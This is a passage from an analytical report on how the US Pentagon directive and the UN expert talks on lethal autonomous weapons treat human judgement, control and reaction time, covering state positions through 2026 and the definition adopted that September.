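The last row matters most for the speed argument because it exempts a supervised weapon protecting an unmanned boat even when the attack is neither fast nor large, and there is no crew whose lives might justify the hurry. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, told Breaking Defense that the change made it easier to develop an armed version of Spot, the robot dog, provided it defends itself against equipment and not people.

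The network clause weakens a practical safeguard, because a crew cannot walk over and disable a weapon that is miles away.

The Department of Defense does not define "time-critical" in the directive. The directive sets no time threshold for exempting a weapon from review, and it does not require anyone to show that a trained officer would be too slow. But officials must document their finding that a weapon is exempt, both before development and before it enters service.

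The exemption also requires supervision, which is hard to reconcile with its purpose. A weapon counts as "operator-supervised" if people can stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when it malfunctions. If a vehicle protection system fires within milliseconds, nobody can stop the first shot. Such a system can meet the definition only if stopping the later shots is enough, or if the damage from the first is acceptable.

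The 2012 version of the directive allowed supervised local defence systems to select targets without senior review, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The 2023 version has much the same effect because it limits the exemption to targeting materiel, meaning military equipment. Under either version, an automatic gun that defends a base by selecting approaching soldiers needs senior review, and the three officials may approve it. Exempt systems can still kill people, since an attacking aircraft or boat counts as equipment and may have a crew.

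Weapons exempt from senior review still need testing, operator training and a legal review. The deputy secretary of defence can waive senior review for other weapons in cases of "urgent military need". Urgency here refers to how soon the forces need the weapon, which may be months, not the seconds in which it has to fire. The Department of Defense stated in 2012 that such a waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause does not include that condition, although other Pentagon directives require legal reviews of new weapons.

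### The order to rewrite the directive

*National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered a review of it every year. Any such update may have changed the 2023 wording quoted here.

In a letter to Hegseth a week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the haste and warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. An enemy might even trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident, so that the host country would restrict American use of its bases. This risk applies to automatic defences, because a weapon that fires at whatever matches a simple threat test gives an enemy a reason to make something harmless match it.

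The evidence suggests that the requirement of appropriate human judgement still stands, at least in the directive. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a Pentagon memo on AI from January "apparently removed" it. But American delegates were still citing the requirement in Geneva in March, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) described it in July as established, though without a clear definition.

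That article covers a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would put the human-judgement standard and the review process into law. It would also require autonomous weapons in general to allow supervision and include a way to intervene or end an engagement. Under the 2023 directive, by contrast, a weapon needs supervision to skip the senior review, but an unsupervised weapon can still win approval by going through that review. But the bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

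### What American diplomats have added since

Since 2018, the United States has expanded its argument from existing systems, mostly by adding detail about what people can decide beforehand. In a 2017 working paper also called *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, American officials had already observed that programming a weapon lets its designers consider questions of targeting during development. The United States quoted this in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General as one way autonomous weapons differ from others.

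The 2024 submission also presents the three systems as a precedent. The Pentagon wrote its definition of an autonomous weapon to describe weapons such as Aegis and Phalanx, which the submission says forces have used for decades "without controversy". That claim is hard to reconcile with the Patriot accidents in the 2018 paper, unless "controversy" refers only to disputes about whether such weapons are legal. The directive does not support Brian Hall's description of the land-based Phalanx as "semi-autonomous", because incoming shells are a general class of target, not targets an operator has selected.

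The United States argues in its submission that if an automatic defence stops an attack and protects the population, the government under attack has more time to deliberate and is under less pressure to strike back at once. Here speed reduces danger, though it is usually thought to increase it. This is a good argument for interceptors, but not for weapons that attack first, because they leave the other side less time to decide.

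In May 2025, the United States counted close-in guns among the weapons that identify their targets, which kept Phalanx within the proposed definition. This made tactical sense, whether or not that was the motive, because it is difficult to argue for banning all autonomous weapons while the category includes a gun that many navies rely on.

The dispute over "control" peaked in the session of 2 to 6 March 2026. The Lieber Institute article reports that the American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Both "good faith" and "care" appear in earlier American documents. Under the directive, people are to use these weapons with "appropriate care". Draft articles from 2023, which the United States submitted with six allies, say that a combatant's reliance on autonomous functions "must be in good faith".

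Replacing "control" with "good faith" and "care" changes what an outsider could check. "Control" describes a relation between a person and a weapon, so an investigator can ask whether the person could have limited or stopped it. "Good faith" and "care" describe how the person behaved. A captain who switched the gun to automatic that morning after studying the flight schedules would easily meet the American wording, and might also meet the Chair's, because "context-appropriate" control can be exercised in advance. But the American wording also seems to allow a commander to take every care in releasing a weapon that nobody could then restrain, while a requirement of control gives other states at least a basis for objecting.

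### From missiles to other targets

Even if every claim about Phalanx is true, its success against missiles does not show how much human involvement is appropriate against other targets. A truck on a road, for example, may have none of the features that make a missile at sea an easy case. The United States made a similar point in the 2018 paper when it argued against general talks on control, writing that insight from one weapon "may only be of limited relevance to other weapons systems". If so, it is also risky to base a forecast about autonomous weapons in general on three air defence systems.

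The United States replies that it draws no such general conclusion. What is "appropriate" varies with context, and the 2024 submission states that an autonomous weapon may suit one environment and not another. Under the draft articles, the lawfulness of relying on autonomy may depend on the expected performance of the function, the alternatives to using it, and "the urgency of the situation". All three factors favor relying on autonomy in a ship's gun. A weapon that hunts parked trucks may perform well, but the situation is not urgent and its operator has plenty of alternatives.

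This reply fairly answers the charge of careless generalisation, and it sensibly treats speed as one consideration among several. But its list of considerations is open-ended and sets no minimum for any of them, so a commander could rely on good performance alone when nothing is urgent. American officials therefore make most of the judgements themselves, one weapon at a time and largely out of public view.

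FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that no part of the department had yet triggered the full senior review, the directive's special procedure for the harder cases. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who had earlier written about these weapons with Paul Scharre, confirmed this before the directive was revised in 2023. The procedure had therefore produced no decisions in about ten years. Perhaps nobody had proposed an autonomous weapon outside the exempt uses, or perhaps the armed services had designed their weapons to stay within them.

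## Which other states accept the argument, and on what conditions?

Many governments accept that a weapon may select and engage targets without a person approving each shot, but few give human reaction time as their reason. Singapore gave this reason explicitly in September 2026, using air defence as its example. Six US allies had earlier joined the United States in treating urgency as one relevant factor. Most other governments that accept control set in advance rely on their reading of the law of war, which would also allow this when targets are slow.

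### Urgency in the record up to 2024

In the Geneva record, "urgent" usually describes the need to negotiate rather than the short time available to respond to an attack. In a 2020 working paper, reprinted in FUNAG's *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Brazil argued that AI was turning into weaponry too fast to allow "long years hesitating" over rules. The UN General Assembly stressed an "urgent need" in the same sense in its first resolution on these weapons, in December 2023.

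We can learn little from the early meetings about what governments had agreed. The Chair of the 2014 meeting of experts had to report "under his own responsibility", according to *2014 Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), so no delegation had to approve the text. *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, an account by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, describes "meaningful human control" as the main common ground that year, but the Chair credited the idea only to "many delegations". Reaching Critical Will also records that the same reporting rule applied in 2015. Speed came up that year in the CNAS talk, but a think tank's speaker does not commit any government.

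Only the reports the GGE later adopted show what the whole group accepted. In November 2017 the group agreed that humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons and that states remain responsible for deploying them, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*. In 2019 it adopted guiding principles, which the treaty's parties endorsed.

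Principle (c) comes closest to the speed argument. It concerns "human-machine interaction", a broad term for the ways people direct or supervise a weapon. This interaction may take various forms and come at various stages of the weapon's life, as long as it ensures that any use complies with the law. How much interaction is necessary depends partly on the operational context. A government could argue that this context includes a short warning time, but the principle leaves the point open.

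The group's 2023 report went further on method. According to Digital Watch, it covers limits on the types of target and on the duration and scope of an operation, which are the usual means of control set in advance. The whole group had therefore accepted the method before 2026 without agreeing that lack of time justifies it. The deadlocked 2021 talks left only a summary by the Chair, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* (2021), so a passage in that summary is not evidence of consensus.

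The United States submitted its 2018 defence of Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot alone, but it submitted the 2023 draft articles, which refer to urgency, jointly with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The joint submission is the broadest support for anything like the speed argument in the record before 2026, but that support is limited because the seven governments treated urgency as neither necessary nor sufficient. They submitted draft articles again in 2025, joined by Czechia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025).

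In 2024 the UN Secretary-General collected governments' views on autonomous weapons for a report to the General Assembly. Automated Decision Research, a research team close to the Stop Killer Robots campaign, summarized them in *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). The overview counts 58 submissions from states and groups of states, 36 of which supported some standard of human control. The summaries for Australia, Austria, Brazil, Canada, Chile and China don't mention human reaction time as a problem, but they are only a few paragraphs long, and the full submissions may say more.

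In its submission, China came fairly close to the argument from speed when it warned that general prohibitions could undermine states' legitimate means of defence. Argentina also asked for a balance between "defensive needs" and humanitarian protection. Both states argue from the need for defence, which would apply equally to a weapon whose operator had an hour to decide.

### The consultation of 28 May 2025

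In den Bosch put his question about direct and earlier control to delegations at an online consultation in May 2025. He also asked which circumstances should determine the amount and timing of control.

He had circulated a background paper on human judgement and control and on a weapon's "critical functions", which are identifying, selecting and engaging a target. Human Rights Watch (2025) understood the paper to treat a kill switch as direct control and preset limits as indirect control, and noted the paper's warning that the value of preset limits depends on their quality. The campaign group Mines Action Canada objected to a passage that seemed to treat kill switches as unproblematic. It recalled earlier discussions of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Because of this bias, an operator who trusts the machine may see no reason to stop it.

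If the paper counts a kill switch as direct control, a fast weapon such as a vehicle protection system would qualify by having an off switch, although nobody could use the switch in time to prevent a shot.

Varella (2025), in *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*, records that Australia, Brazil, France and Germany said direct control is not always necessary. Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects and engages a target. Australia said that the law does not necessarily require control while the weapon does this, and that the right level of control depends on the context and the type of weapon.

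France answered in more detail, saying that people should exercise control while developing and programming the weapon, and again when they define its "operational framework", which includes the rules of engagement and a mission limited in time, space and objectives. The operator must then be able to monitor the weapon's reliability. France added that some situations need more direct control during use, for example to deactivate the weapon if necessary and "when feasible". That condition could cover a ship's gun in the last few seconds of an engagement, though France did not give that example.

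Russia also accepted indirect methods. It listed limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, along with timely intervention, deactivation and realistic testing. But it wanted each state to choose its own methods, so none of these would bind a government that preferred another.

Austria disagreed about the starting point, saying that control is always necessary, during both development and engagement. It sees indirect control as different in quality from direct control, but not necessarily earlier. A sailor who watches the gun on automatic and can switch it off might exercise indirect control. It is less clear what would satisfy Austria in a vehicle protection system. Limits that still apply while the weapon fires might be enough, but Austria did not discuss this.

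No state in Varella's account cites reaction time as a reason to do without human control, though the account is not comprehensive and a delegation may have mentioned it. Only two non-governmental organisations, Human Rights Watch and the Interagency Institute, raised the time available to people, and both treated a shortage of it as a threat to human control.

The answers therefore support control set in advance, but not necessarily the speed argument. The operator of the loitering munition above a parked radar truck has plenty of time to decide, yet Germany's and Australia's answers could still allow people to set the limits beforehand and leave the rest to the munition. The speed argument is that a person should normally decide, with an exception when there is no time. A government that does not accept direct control as the normal rule does not need that exception.

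Governments that agree on timing can still disagree on whether they want new law. Brazil and Australia both said that direct control is not always necessary. Brazil supports a binding treaty and finds a requirement of meaningful human control implicit in humanitarian law. Australia told the Secretary-General in 2024 that it did not support treaty negotiations and that humanitarian law contains no express requirement of human control.

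Some statements also sound stricter than they are. At the session in March 2025, Italy called for human control "at all times and across the entire life cycle" of a weapon, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2025), a transcript of the session's second day. Italy counted design, and even political direction before development, as stages of control. Its position is therefore closer to France's than to a demand that a sailor approve each shot, although "at all times", read literally, would rule out a gun that fires by itself. Sweden wanted to preserve human control over the use of force but said that the specific measures must depend on context. Finland considered "context-appropriate" a necessary caveat wherever the text mentioned human control.

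In November 2025 a large group of states, including Austria, Brazil, France, Germany and Pakistan, told the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties (2025) that they saw "growing convergence" around context-appropriate human judgement and control. Austria and Germany can both accept this wording because it does not fix when a person must act. Israel, Russia and the United States had opposed it in May.

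### Singapore's air-defence example

In September 2026 delegations argued over a draft paragraph on human control. Ireland had proposed that people must judge whether a weapon's use is lawful and keep "the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation" of the system. Singapore objected that this seemed to require constant human control and so contradicted the idea of autonomy, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one afternoon's debate.

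Singapore then argued from speed, asking delegations to consider an air defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds. It said a person is unlikely to have "the cognitive ability or the capacity to intervene meaningfully" in that time, so it considered Ireland's wording impossible to put into practice. This objection depends on how little time there is to act, whereas the complaint about autonomy would apply equally to a munition that circles for hours.

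Singapore is right about the sailor who has only eight seconds to respond to a missile. But an air defence system may operate for hours or days, and between attacks its crew has time to switch it off, change its speed limits or narrow the zone in which it may fire. The short time before one shot does not show that the crew is unable to make these changes during the rest of the operation.

In its reply to Singapore, Norway took Ireland's wording to mean that if the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon then. It did not think the wording demanded constant direct control. Suppose a ship's crew learns at noon that an airliner will cross the area at one o'clock. On Norway's reading, the crew must be able to restrict the gun or go back to approving shots before the airliner arrives, but nobody has to approve each shot at a missile in the meantime.

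So Norway and Singapore could probably both accept the ship's gun. They would disagree only if the law required a new judgement within the eight seconds, perhaps because a friendly helicopter had just flown into the line of fire. Norway wanted the text to mention reassessment "by changing circumstances", because a decision made before the weapon is switched on may be enough in some cases but not all.

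Finland shared Singapore's concern but gave a different reason. It said every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack. An artillery shell in flight is a simple example. Unlike Singapore's argument, which depends on how fast people can think, Finland's would still apply if the operator were quicker or better trained.

Finland added that an autonomous weapon may have an advantage here, because its onboard software can abort an attack after a person no longer can. This is a fair point, but the software can react only to changes it can detect. Phalanx, for instance, would still fire on a friendly jet that met its criteria for a threat.

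Neither camp asked for human approval of every shot. Pakistan supported Ireland's wording partly because it stated plainly that control need not be constant and direct. China preferred to keep "human judgement and control" together, but it also wanted to retain a sentence saying that control need not be constant, because that sentence took account of different battlefield conditions. The two camps therefore disagree less about missile defence in practice than their dispute over wording suggests. They mostly disagree about what else a government must do before it lets a weapon fire by itself.

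### Restricting the targets and the places

The United States' exemption for local defence covers only weapons that select equipment as targets. Some governments would instead exempt missile-defence guns by defining "lethal" narrowly. According to Varella (2025), in *Disarmament is Always the Smartest Choice*, Russia argued in March 2025 that a "lethal" weapon must at least end lives or perhaps damage health, and that damage to objects does not count. Singapore proposed limiting the term to weapons "designed to kill", and Israel and South Korea also supported narrow readings.

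On such a reading, a gun built only to destroy missiles would not be a lethal autonomous weapon, so new rules would not apply to it and its owners would not need to show that a person is too slow. Norway objected that this would confine the talks to weapons aimed at people, and Switzerland was also sceptical of a narrow scope. Singapore's air-defence example makes more sense under the wider definition Norway defended, because otherwise the rules that worried Singapore would not cover a system that only intercepts missiles.

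Other governments distinguish between targeting objects and targeting people, and want to ban weapons that target people. Twelve of the 58 submissions in 2024 referred to the need for such a ban. Austria wanted to prohibit weapons that select and engage people in a way that violates their dignity, and to regulate the rest so that humans keep meaningful control. It also told the May 2025 consultation that defining these weapons broadly would not mean banning all of them. Under Austria's approach, a gun that shoots down missiles could therefore remain lawful if humans kept meaningful control of it.

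In September 2026, the ICRC asked for the text to limit autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", as an earlier draft had done. Both a crewed tank and a missile meet this condition, so it would not limit the weapons to unmanned targets.

Ireland would consider whether civilians are present, how hard the target is to distinguish, how reliably the weapon can comply with the law, and how predictably it behaves. The factors Varella reports do not include how much time a person has to decide. Mexico also considered populated areas a reason for more control, and Chile recommended in 2024 that forces avoid using autonomous weapons in cities. For these governments, a ship's gun on the open sea would be a comparatively easy case even if the missile it was firing at were slow.

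Human Rights Watch doubts that a weapon justified for use in one place will stay there. Governments once defended cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets, as safe to use against tanks in a desert, and then repeatedly used them in towns. Phalanx's move from ships to land bases gives this worry some support, but the land version has tighter limits on targets, which shows that a force can adapt a weapon to its new surroundings. A condition on where a weapon may be used is therefore more useful if it requires a new assessment when the weapon moves.

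### Limits on time, area and number of engagements

In September 2026 the ICRC insisted that certain measures apply to every autonomous weapon, including limits on its targets, duration and area of operation. It said that the details would vary by case and that the draft set no maximum area or time. Some measures require only that the user be able to restrict the weapon, not that the user always do so. The ICRC also said the measures reflect how armed forces already use autonomous weapons. A ship's crew would have little difficulty complying if it can choose when its gun is on automatic and where it may fire.

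A limit on the number of engagements, meaning how many attacks a weapon may carry out before a person has to authorise more, is more awkward for missile defence. An earlier draft mentioned this limit. Denmark welcomed its deletion, but Portugal, Ireland, Egypt, Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC wanted it restored. Norway said such a limit helps keep the results in line with what the commander intended when switching the weapon on.

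A strict limit on the number of targets could be disastrous in a saturation attack. If the crew sets the limit at five and eight missiles arrive, the gun stops firing while three are still approaching. A limit of one or two makes much more sense for a munition that seeks out vehicles, because its own side isn't left undefended when it stops. Under the ICRC's explanation of "can", a ship's captain could set the limit high or leave it off, which avoids most of the problem.

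China found even the familiar references to scale, duration and geographical area too restrictive and wanted to keep only the types of target, because forces may satisfy the law by different means in different battles. This objection is understandable for an air defence site that has to operate for months. But a weapon that roams in search of targets becomes harder to predict the longer and farther it travels, and limiting only the types of target doesn't address that.

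### A person able to stop the weapon

Mexico told the May 2025 consultation that control includes being able to deactivate a weapon or end its attack in certain situations, and to intervene when circumstances have changed. It also wanted users to be able to influence a weapon when they recognise a bias or an unexpected assessment of a target. France's requirement was weaker because it depended on feasibility, and Russia's was weaker still because it left the choice to each state.

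China proposed in September 2026 that developers build "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities" into weapons as needed, and pointed out that some small weapons deactivate themselves when they lose their connection. Automatic deactivation limits a weapon without anyone having to act quickly, so it works better than a kill switch when there are only seconds to respond. It also means that stopping a weapon, as China describes it, does not always involve a person.

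Pakistan wanted the text to require capacity, meaning an ability to act, and not only care, which is a standard of conduct. It read the draft then under discussion as letting a state satisfy the paragraph by deciding in good faith that a weapon's use would be lawful, even if no one could restrain the weapon afterwards. Similarly, Bangladesh did not want human involvement to become "merely remote or procedural", and Nigeria did not want indirect control to permit a nominal human role.

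Pakistan did not respond to Singapore's example or say how quickly a person must be able to intervene. Most missile defences would meet its condition if a crew only has to be able to switch the system off between attacks. But if a person must be able to stop each shot, the condition would rule out vehicle protection systems and the use of a ship's gun against the fastest missiles. Pakistan accepts that control need not be constant, which suggests the less strict requirement, but its remarks do not settle the matter.

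### No condition beyond existing law

Several governments treat human control as a way of complying with humanitarian law rather than as a separate legal requirement, or let its form depend almost entirely on circumstances. The table shows their positions according to Varella and the United Nations transcript.

| State | Position | When |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Control is a means of complying with the law, not a separate duty | May 2025 |
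| Russia | Each state chooses its own methods of control | May 2025 |
| South Korea | New rules need clear definitions, and the talks should focus on concrete measures | May 2025 |
| Canada | Control may be direct or indirect, before or during an attack | September 2026 |
| Israel | Existing law is sufficient | September 2026 |
| Japan | The judgement the law requires depends on the case | September 2026 |
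| United Kingdom | Human control is one part of a broader set of controls | September 2026 |

These governments differ in what they want. The United Kingdom acknowledged in May 2025 that humanitarian law does not itself require human control, but called control essential for complying with it. It said people must be able to make informed judgements about using the weapon and to control its effects. In September 2026 it warned that focusing on one moment in a weapon's life could mean overlooking other safeguards. Japan supported the British proposal to connect human judgement with the measures that put it into effect. On this view, a captain's decision to switch a gun to automatic matters only if the settings make the gun behave as the captain intended.

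Israel wanted fewer requirements. It said that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it, without continuously supervising the weapon. It objected to wording that might require a person to determine the lawfulness of each specific use. It also wanted the text to present the listed measures as examples to use "where appropriate". With these changes, a government could rely on a decision made well before an attack, with less obligation to show that anyone had reconsidered it.

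Israel did not mention reaction time in that speech, although its Iron Dome and Trophy systems would have been obvious examples. One plausible reason is that the speed argument invites the reply that a person should decide whenever there is enough time. Denying any general duty of direct control leaves a government free to let weapons act without a human decision in slow attacks too.

The same may apply to other governments in the table. None of their statements summarised there relies on human reaction time, though Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom had accepted urgency as a factor in the draft articles of 2023. They seem to regard it as one useful consideration in a broader case for flexibility.

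India's position is less clear. It submitted its own working paper on these weapons in 2025, according to UNODA (2025). In March of that year, South Korea named India among the states that did not want the draft to refer to "development and use" throughout. That position concerns which stages of a weapon's life the rules should cover, so it does not show whether India thinks a short warning time justifies leaving the decision to a machine.

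## What do the texts agreed in 2026 say about time?

The rolling text of 18 December 2025 has no exception for attacks that come too fast for a person to respond. The report that the experts adopted on 4 September 2026 appears to have none either. The Chair did not mention one when he summarised the report, and neither did Brazil, Cuba or France when they listed what the report had left out.

An exception for urgency would have little effect, because neither text seems to require a person to act while a weapon is selecting and engaging a target. A ship's gun can therefore run on automatic without such an exception, and so can a slow weapon.

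Neither text is binding. The December draft begins with the statement that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". States reached consensus on the September report, but only as a set of elements for some future instrument. Turkey stated for the record that it understands "must" in the report to describe obligations that a state already has.

### Time in the December draft

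The GGE on LAWS draft lists measures through which states "should ensure" human judgement and control. Several concern time, but none contains a number.

One measure is that the people responsible for a weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. A captain who leaves the gun on automatic could limit the duration to a six-hour passage or to six weeks. Six weeks would be much harder to defend, because the captain can't foresee which aircraft will be nearby by the end.

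Another is that people can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The draft does not specify whether "timely" means soon enough to stop the first shot or only the next attack, and the crew of a vehicle protection system could meet only the looser standard. This matters less because the "and/or" would let a weapon comply by shutting itself down, even if nobody could deactivate it in time.

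The draft would also confine a weapon to "a defined perimeter" and to military objects, which include both missiles and crewed bombers. A perimeter suits a gun that guards a base, but ships and tanks move. If the perimeter may move with a tank, it passes through every street on the tank's route and protects the people there much less than a fixed one would.

The measure that stops a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention may be the most important one for control set in advance, because the limits a crew sets are of little use if the software can later change them.

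The firmest provision prohibits using a lethal autonomous weapon system if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. The less time a crew has to correct the weapon during an attack, the more compliance depends on the settings they chose beforehand.

### The same clauses in September

In the final week of talks, the Chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Israel said the change was attractive because the old order could suggest "ongoing human control over the operation of the system", according to the United Nations transcript. Norway, which regarded even the old phrase as a major concession, was sceptical. Pakistan feared that without "human" in front of "control", readers might think a machine could exercise that control over itself.

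The new order was adopted. The Chair, Brazil and the United States all used it when they described the adopted report to a preparatory meeting the following week, and Italy added that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly". Ireland had wanted people to keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation, the wording Singapore opposed with its air-defence example. Nothing in the Chair's summary suggests that the report kept this requirement.

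The reversal changes little for the ship's gun, because the December wording already allowed control in advance. It probably matters more for weapons whose operators have plenty of time, because it weakens one textual argument for keeping a person involved during the attack.

The other clauses are harder to trace because the Chair kept revising the list of measures and moved the most disputed paragraphs to informal meetings. The table gives the last clear evidence of each clause.

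| December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | The number of engagements was missing from the draft by 1 September. The Chair's draft of 3 September seems to have followed the group's 2023 report, which covers duration and area but sets no limit on engagements |
| Timely deactivation, or self-deactivation | Still in the draft on 1 September, when China proposed requiring it only "as needed" |
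| A defined perimeter and military objects only | Apparently gone by 1 September, when the ICRC asked for a restriction to military objectives "by nature" |
| No significant change to mission parameters without a person | Apparently still in the text on the afternoon of 4 September, but France listed it among the missing elements a week later |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Control and human judgement, exercised directly or indirectly |

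The adopted report contains measures of this kind. Brazil called them a "baseline", while Panama regretted the loss of some practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. Neither said whether the clauses on duration and deactivation had been kept.

### A gun that hits only missiles

Paragraph 25 of the adopted report defines the weapons to which this applies. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! post by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, quotes it in full. A LAWS is a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life", without intervention by a person operating the system. An earlier version of the Chair's wording, quoted in a working paper by Sari (2026), refers only to a system that can identify, select and engage a target, with no mention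 of loss of life.

A ship far out at sea might carry a gun that can hit only missiles, because its software rejects every other object and the crew cannot change that. Destroying a missile there kills nobody, because missiles have no one aboard. On a plain reading, paragraph 25 does not cover this gun. The December draft did, because it included weapons used only to destroy objects.

Paragraph 25 covers a gun that can also hit crewed aircraft, such as Phalanx, whose computer tests an object's speed and course without checking whether anyone is aboard. The gun is covered even if it spends its whole service life shooting at missiles and never hurts anybody, because it is still capable of killing a pilot.

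That result depends on the word "capable". Without it, one could read the category as covering a weapon only when it actually engaged a target in a way that resulted in loss of life. The gun would then be outside the category on the day it hit a missile and inside on the day it hit a jet, so its designers could not know in advance which rules to build it for.

Before the report's adoption, the Chair tried to rule out this reading. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows, "including the manner of engagement". He added that the group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. Under such a definition, the owner of a Phalanx could have argued that the gun exists to stop missiles and that any danger to pilots is incidental.

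The Chair's explanation is good evidence of how the group understood the paragraph, but it isn't part of the paragraph, so a government that dislikes his reading of "capable" can answer that it agreed only to the wording. When he invited comments, only Turkey spoke. It called the definition descriptive and open to later revision, and did not say whether it shared his reading. Colombia later asked for future work to be based on both the report and the Chair's explanations.

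His explanation also doesn't settle whose loss of life counts, which paragraph 25 doesn't specify. A counter-rocket gun on a base near a town might kill someone with a falling shell, and a vehicle protection system might kill a person standing beside the tank. If those deaths count, almost any defensive weapon that fires near people is "capable", and the missile-only gun is excluded mainly because it is at sea. If only people in or at the target count, many vehicle protection systems are excluded too, despite the danger they pose to bystanders.

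Software raises a similar difficulty. The land version of Phalanx engages only incoming projectiles, while the ship's version can also fire at boats. If a crew could make a gun fire at boats by changing a setting, it would be odd to call the gun incapable of it. Whether the gun is incapable is less clear if the manufacturer would have to rewrite the program.

### Networks, raids and the room for exclusions

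Fast defences often consist of several machines, such as a radar on one ship and a launcher on another. Earlier drafts covered technological components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon. The adopted paragraph refers to components "operating together", which in the Chair's view means the same. Sari doubts that the two phrases are equivalent. In a network, one sensor may find the target, another confirm it and a third machine fire, and the arrangement can change from one attack to the next. He argues that the paragraph, read literally, could cover equipment that is merely capable of contributing. A state might then have to include a distant radar in its legal review of the weapon. That would be a burden, but a reasonable one where the crew relies on that radar to avoid firing on airliners.

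Paragraph 25 also distinguishes between two ways of choosing targets in advance, a distinction that matters in a saturation attack. The Chair said that a weapon remains a LAWS if people give it a category of targets and the weapon selects which of them to engage. A gun set to fire at anything fast that approaches the ship works this way. The Chair contrasted this with "a specific group of targets" that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified, such as a particular formation.

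The contrast implies that a weapon sent against such a group may fall outside the definition. Suppose an officer sees eight missiles approaching, judges that they are a single hostile raid and authorizes the gun to fire on those eight tracks. The gun still chooses the order in which it shoots. The eight tracks resemble the Chair's formation more than an open category. If this reading is right, the gun could stay outside the definition even under a heavy attack, provided the crew had time for that one decision. If a raid appeared seconds before impact, the crew would have to rely on a category again.

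The clause in the December draft that allowed for excluding certain types of systems corresponds to paragraph 25C of the September report. Turkey described that paragraph as keeping the definition "without prejudice to future understandings" and did not mention exclusions. Governments can therefore still revise the definition, and could presumably agree an exemption, but the Chair and the United States reported none for defensive weapons when they presented the result. The phrase about loss of life comes closest to an exemption, but it could exempt only weapons that cannot kill.

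### What disappeared, and who wanted it gone

On the morning of 3 September, before the last night's deletions, the Chair removed a paragraph against making, acquiring or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with humanitarian law. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the loss. Switzerland called what remained "a minimum substantive basis", and Belgium warned against weakening the text further.

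More went before the end. The United Nations transcript of the following week's preparatory meeting records the complaints:

- Brazil missed the requirements of reliability, predictability and traceability. It also said that the report failed to recognise the prohibition on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit.
- Cuba missed the same requirements, along with explainability and ethical considerations.
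- France listed legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon's changes to its own mission parameters, details of testing, and the practical side of accountability.

Brazil said that every earlier version of the rolling text had contained the three requirements it named, but the December draft does not contain them. On 2 September Mexico welcomed "the introduction of predictability, explainability and traceability", so at least some of this wording seems to have entered the text during 2026. Compared with the December draft, the more serious losses are the limit on changes to mission parameters and, if Brazil is right, the prohibition on weapons with uncontrollable effects.

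Both matter for fast weapons. A crew with no time to intervene depends entirely on the gun doing what they expected when they switched it on. Traceability matters because, after an engagement that lasted two seconds, the gun's own records may be the only way to find out why it fired.

The evidence that the cuts came late is fairly strong. Austria told the preparatory meeting, in front of the other delegations, that "a few delegations" had brought partly fundamental changes "at last minute". Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes the director of Stop Killer Robots saying the text was "substantially diluted in the last hours". She is an interested party, but her account agrees with Austria's. The Chair had stopped the clock on Friday afternoon and asked the treaty's parties to reconvene at 7.30 that evening,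 which is why Reuters dates the agreement to Saturday, while the official date is Friday 4 September.

The evidence about who pressed for the cuts is much weaker. Austria named nobody. Reuters reports that the talks ran late amid opposition from states such as the United States and Russia, and that Washington wanted flexibility on human judgement, but it does not link either government to a particular deletion. The day before adoption, the United States had said its remaining concern was stating the law accurately, and Russia had asked for time to study new passages. A week later, the United States listed the review of modified weapons among the subjects on which the group had run out of time. That would fit an objection to that clause from the United States or from someone else equally well.

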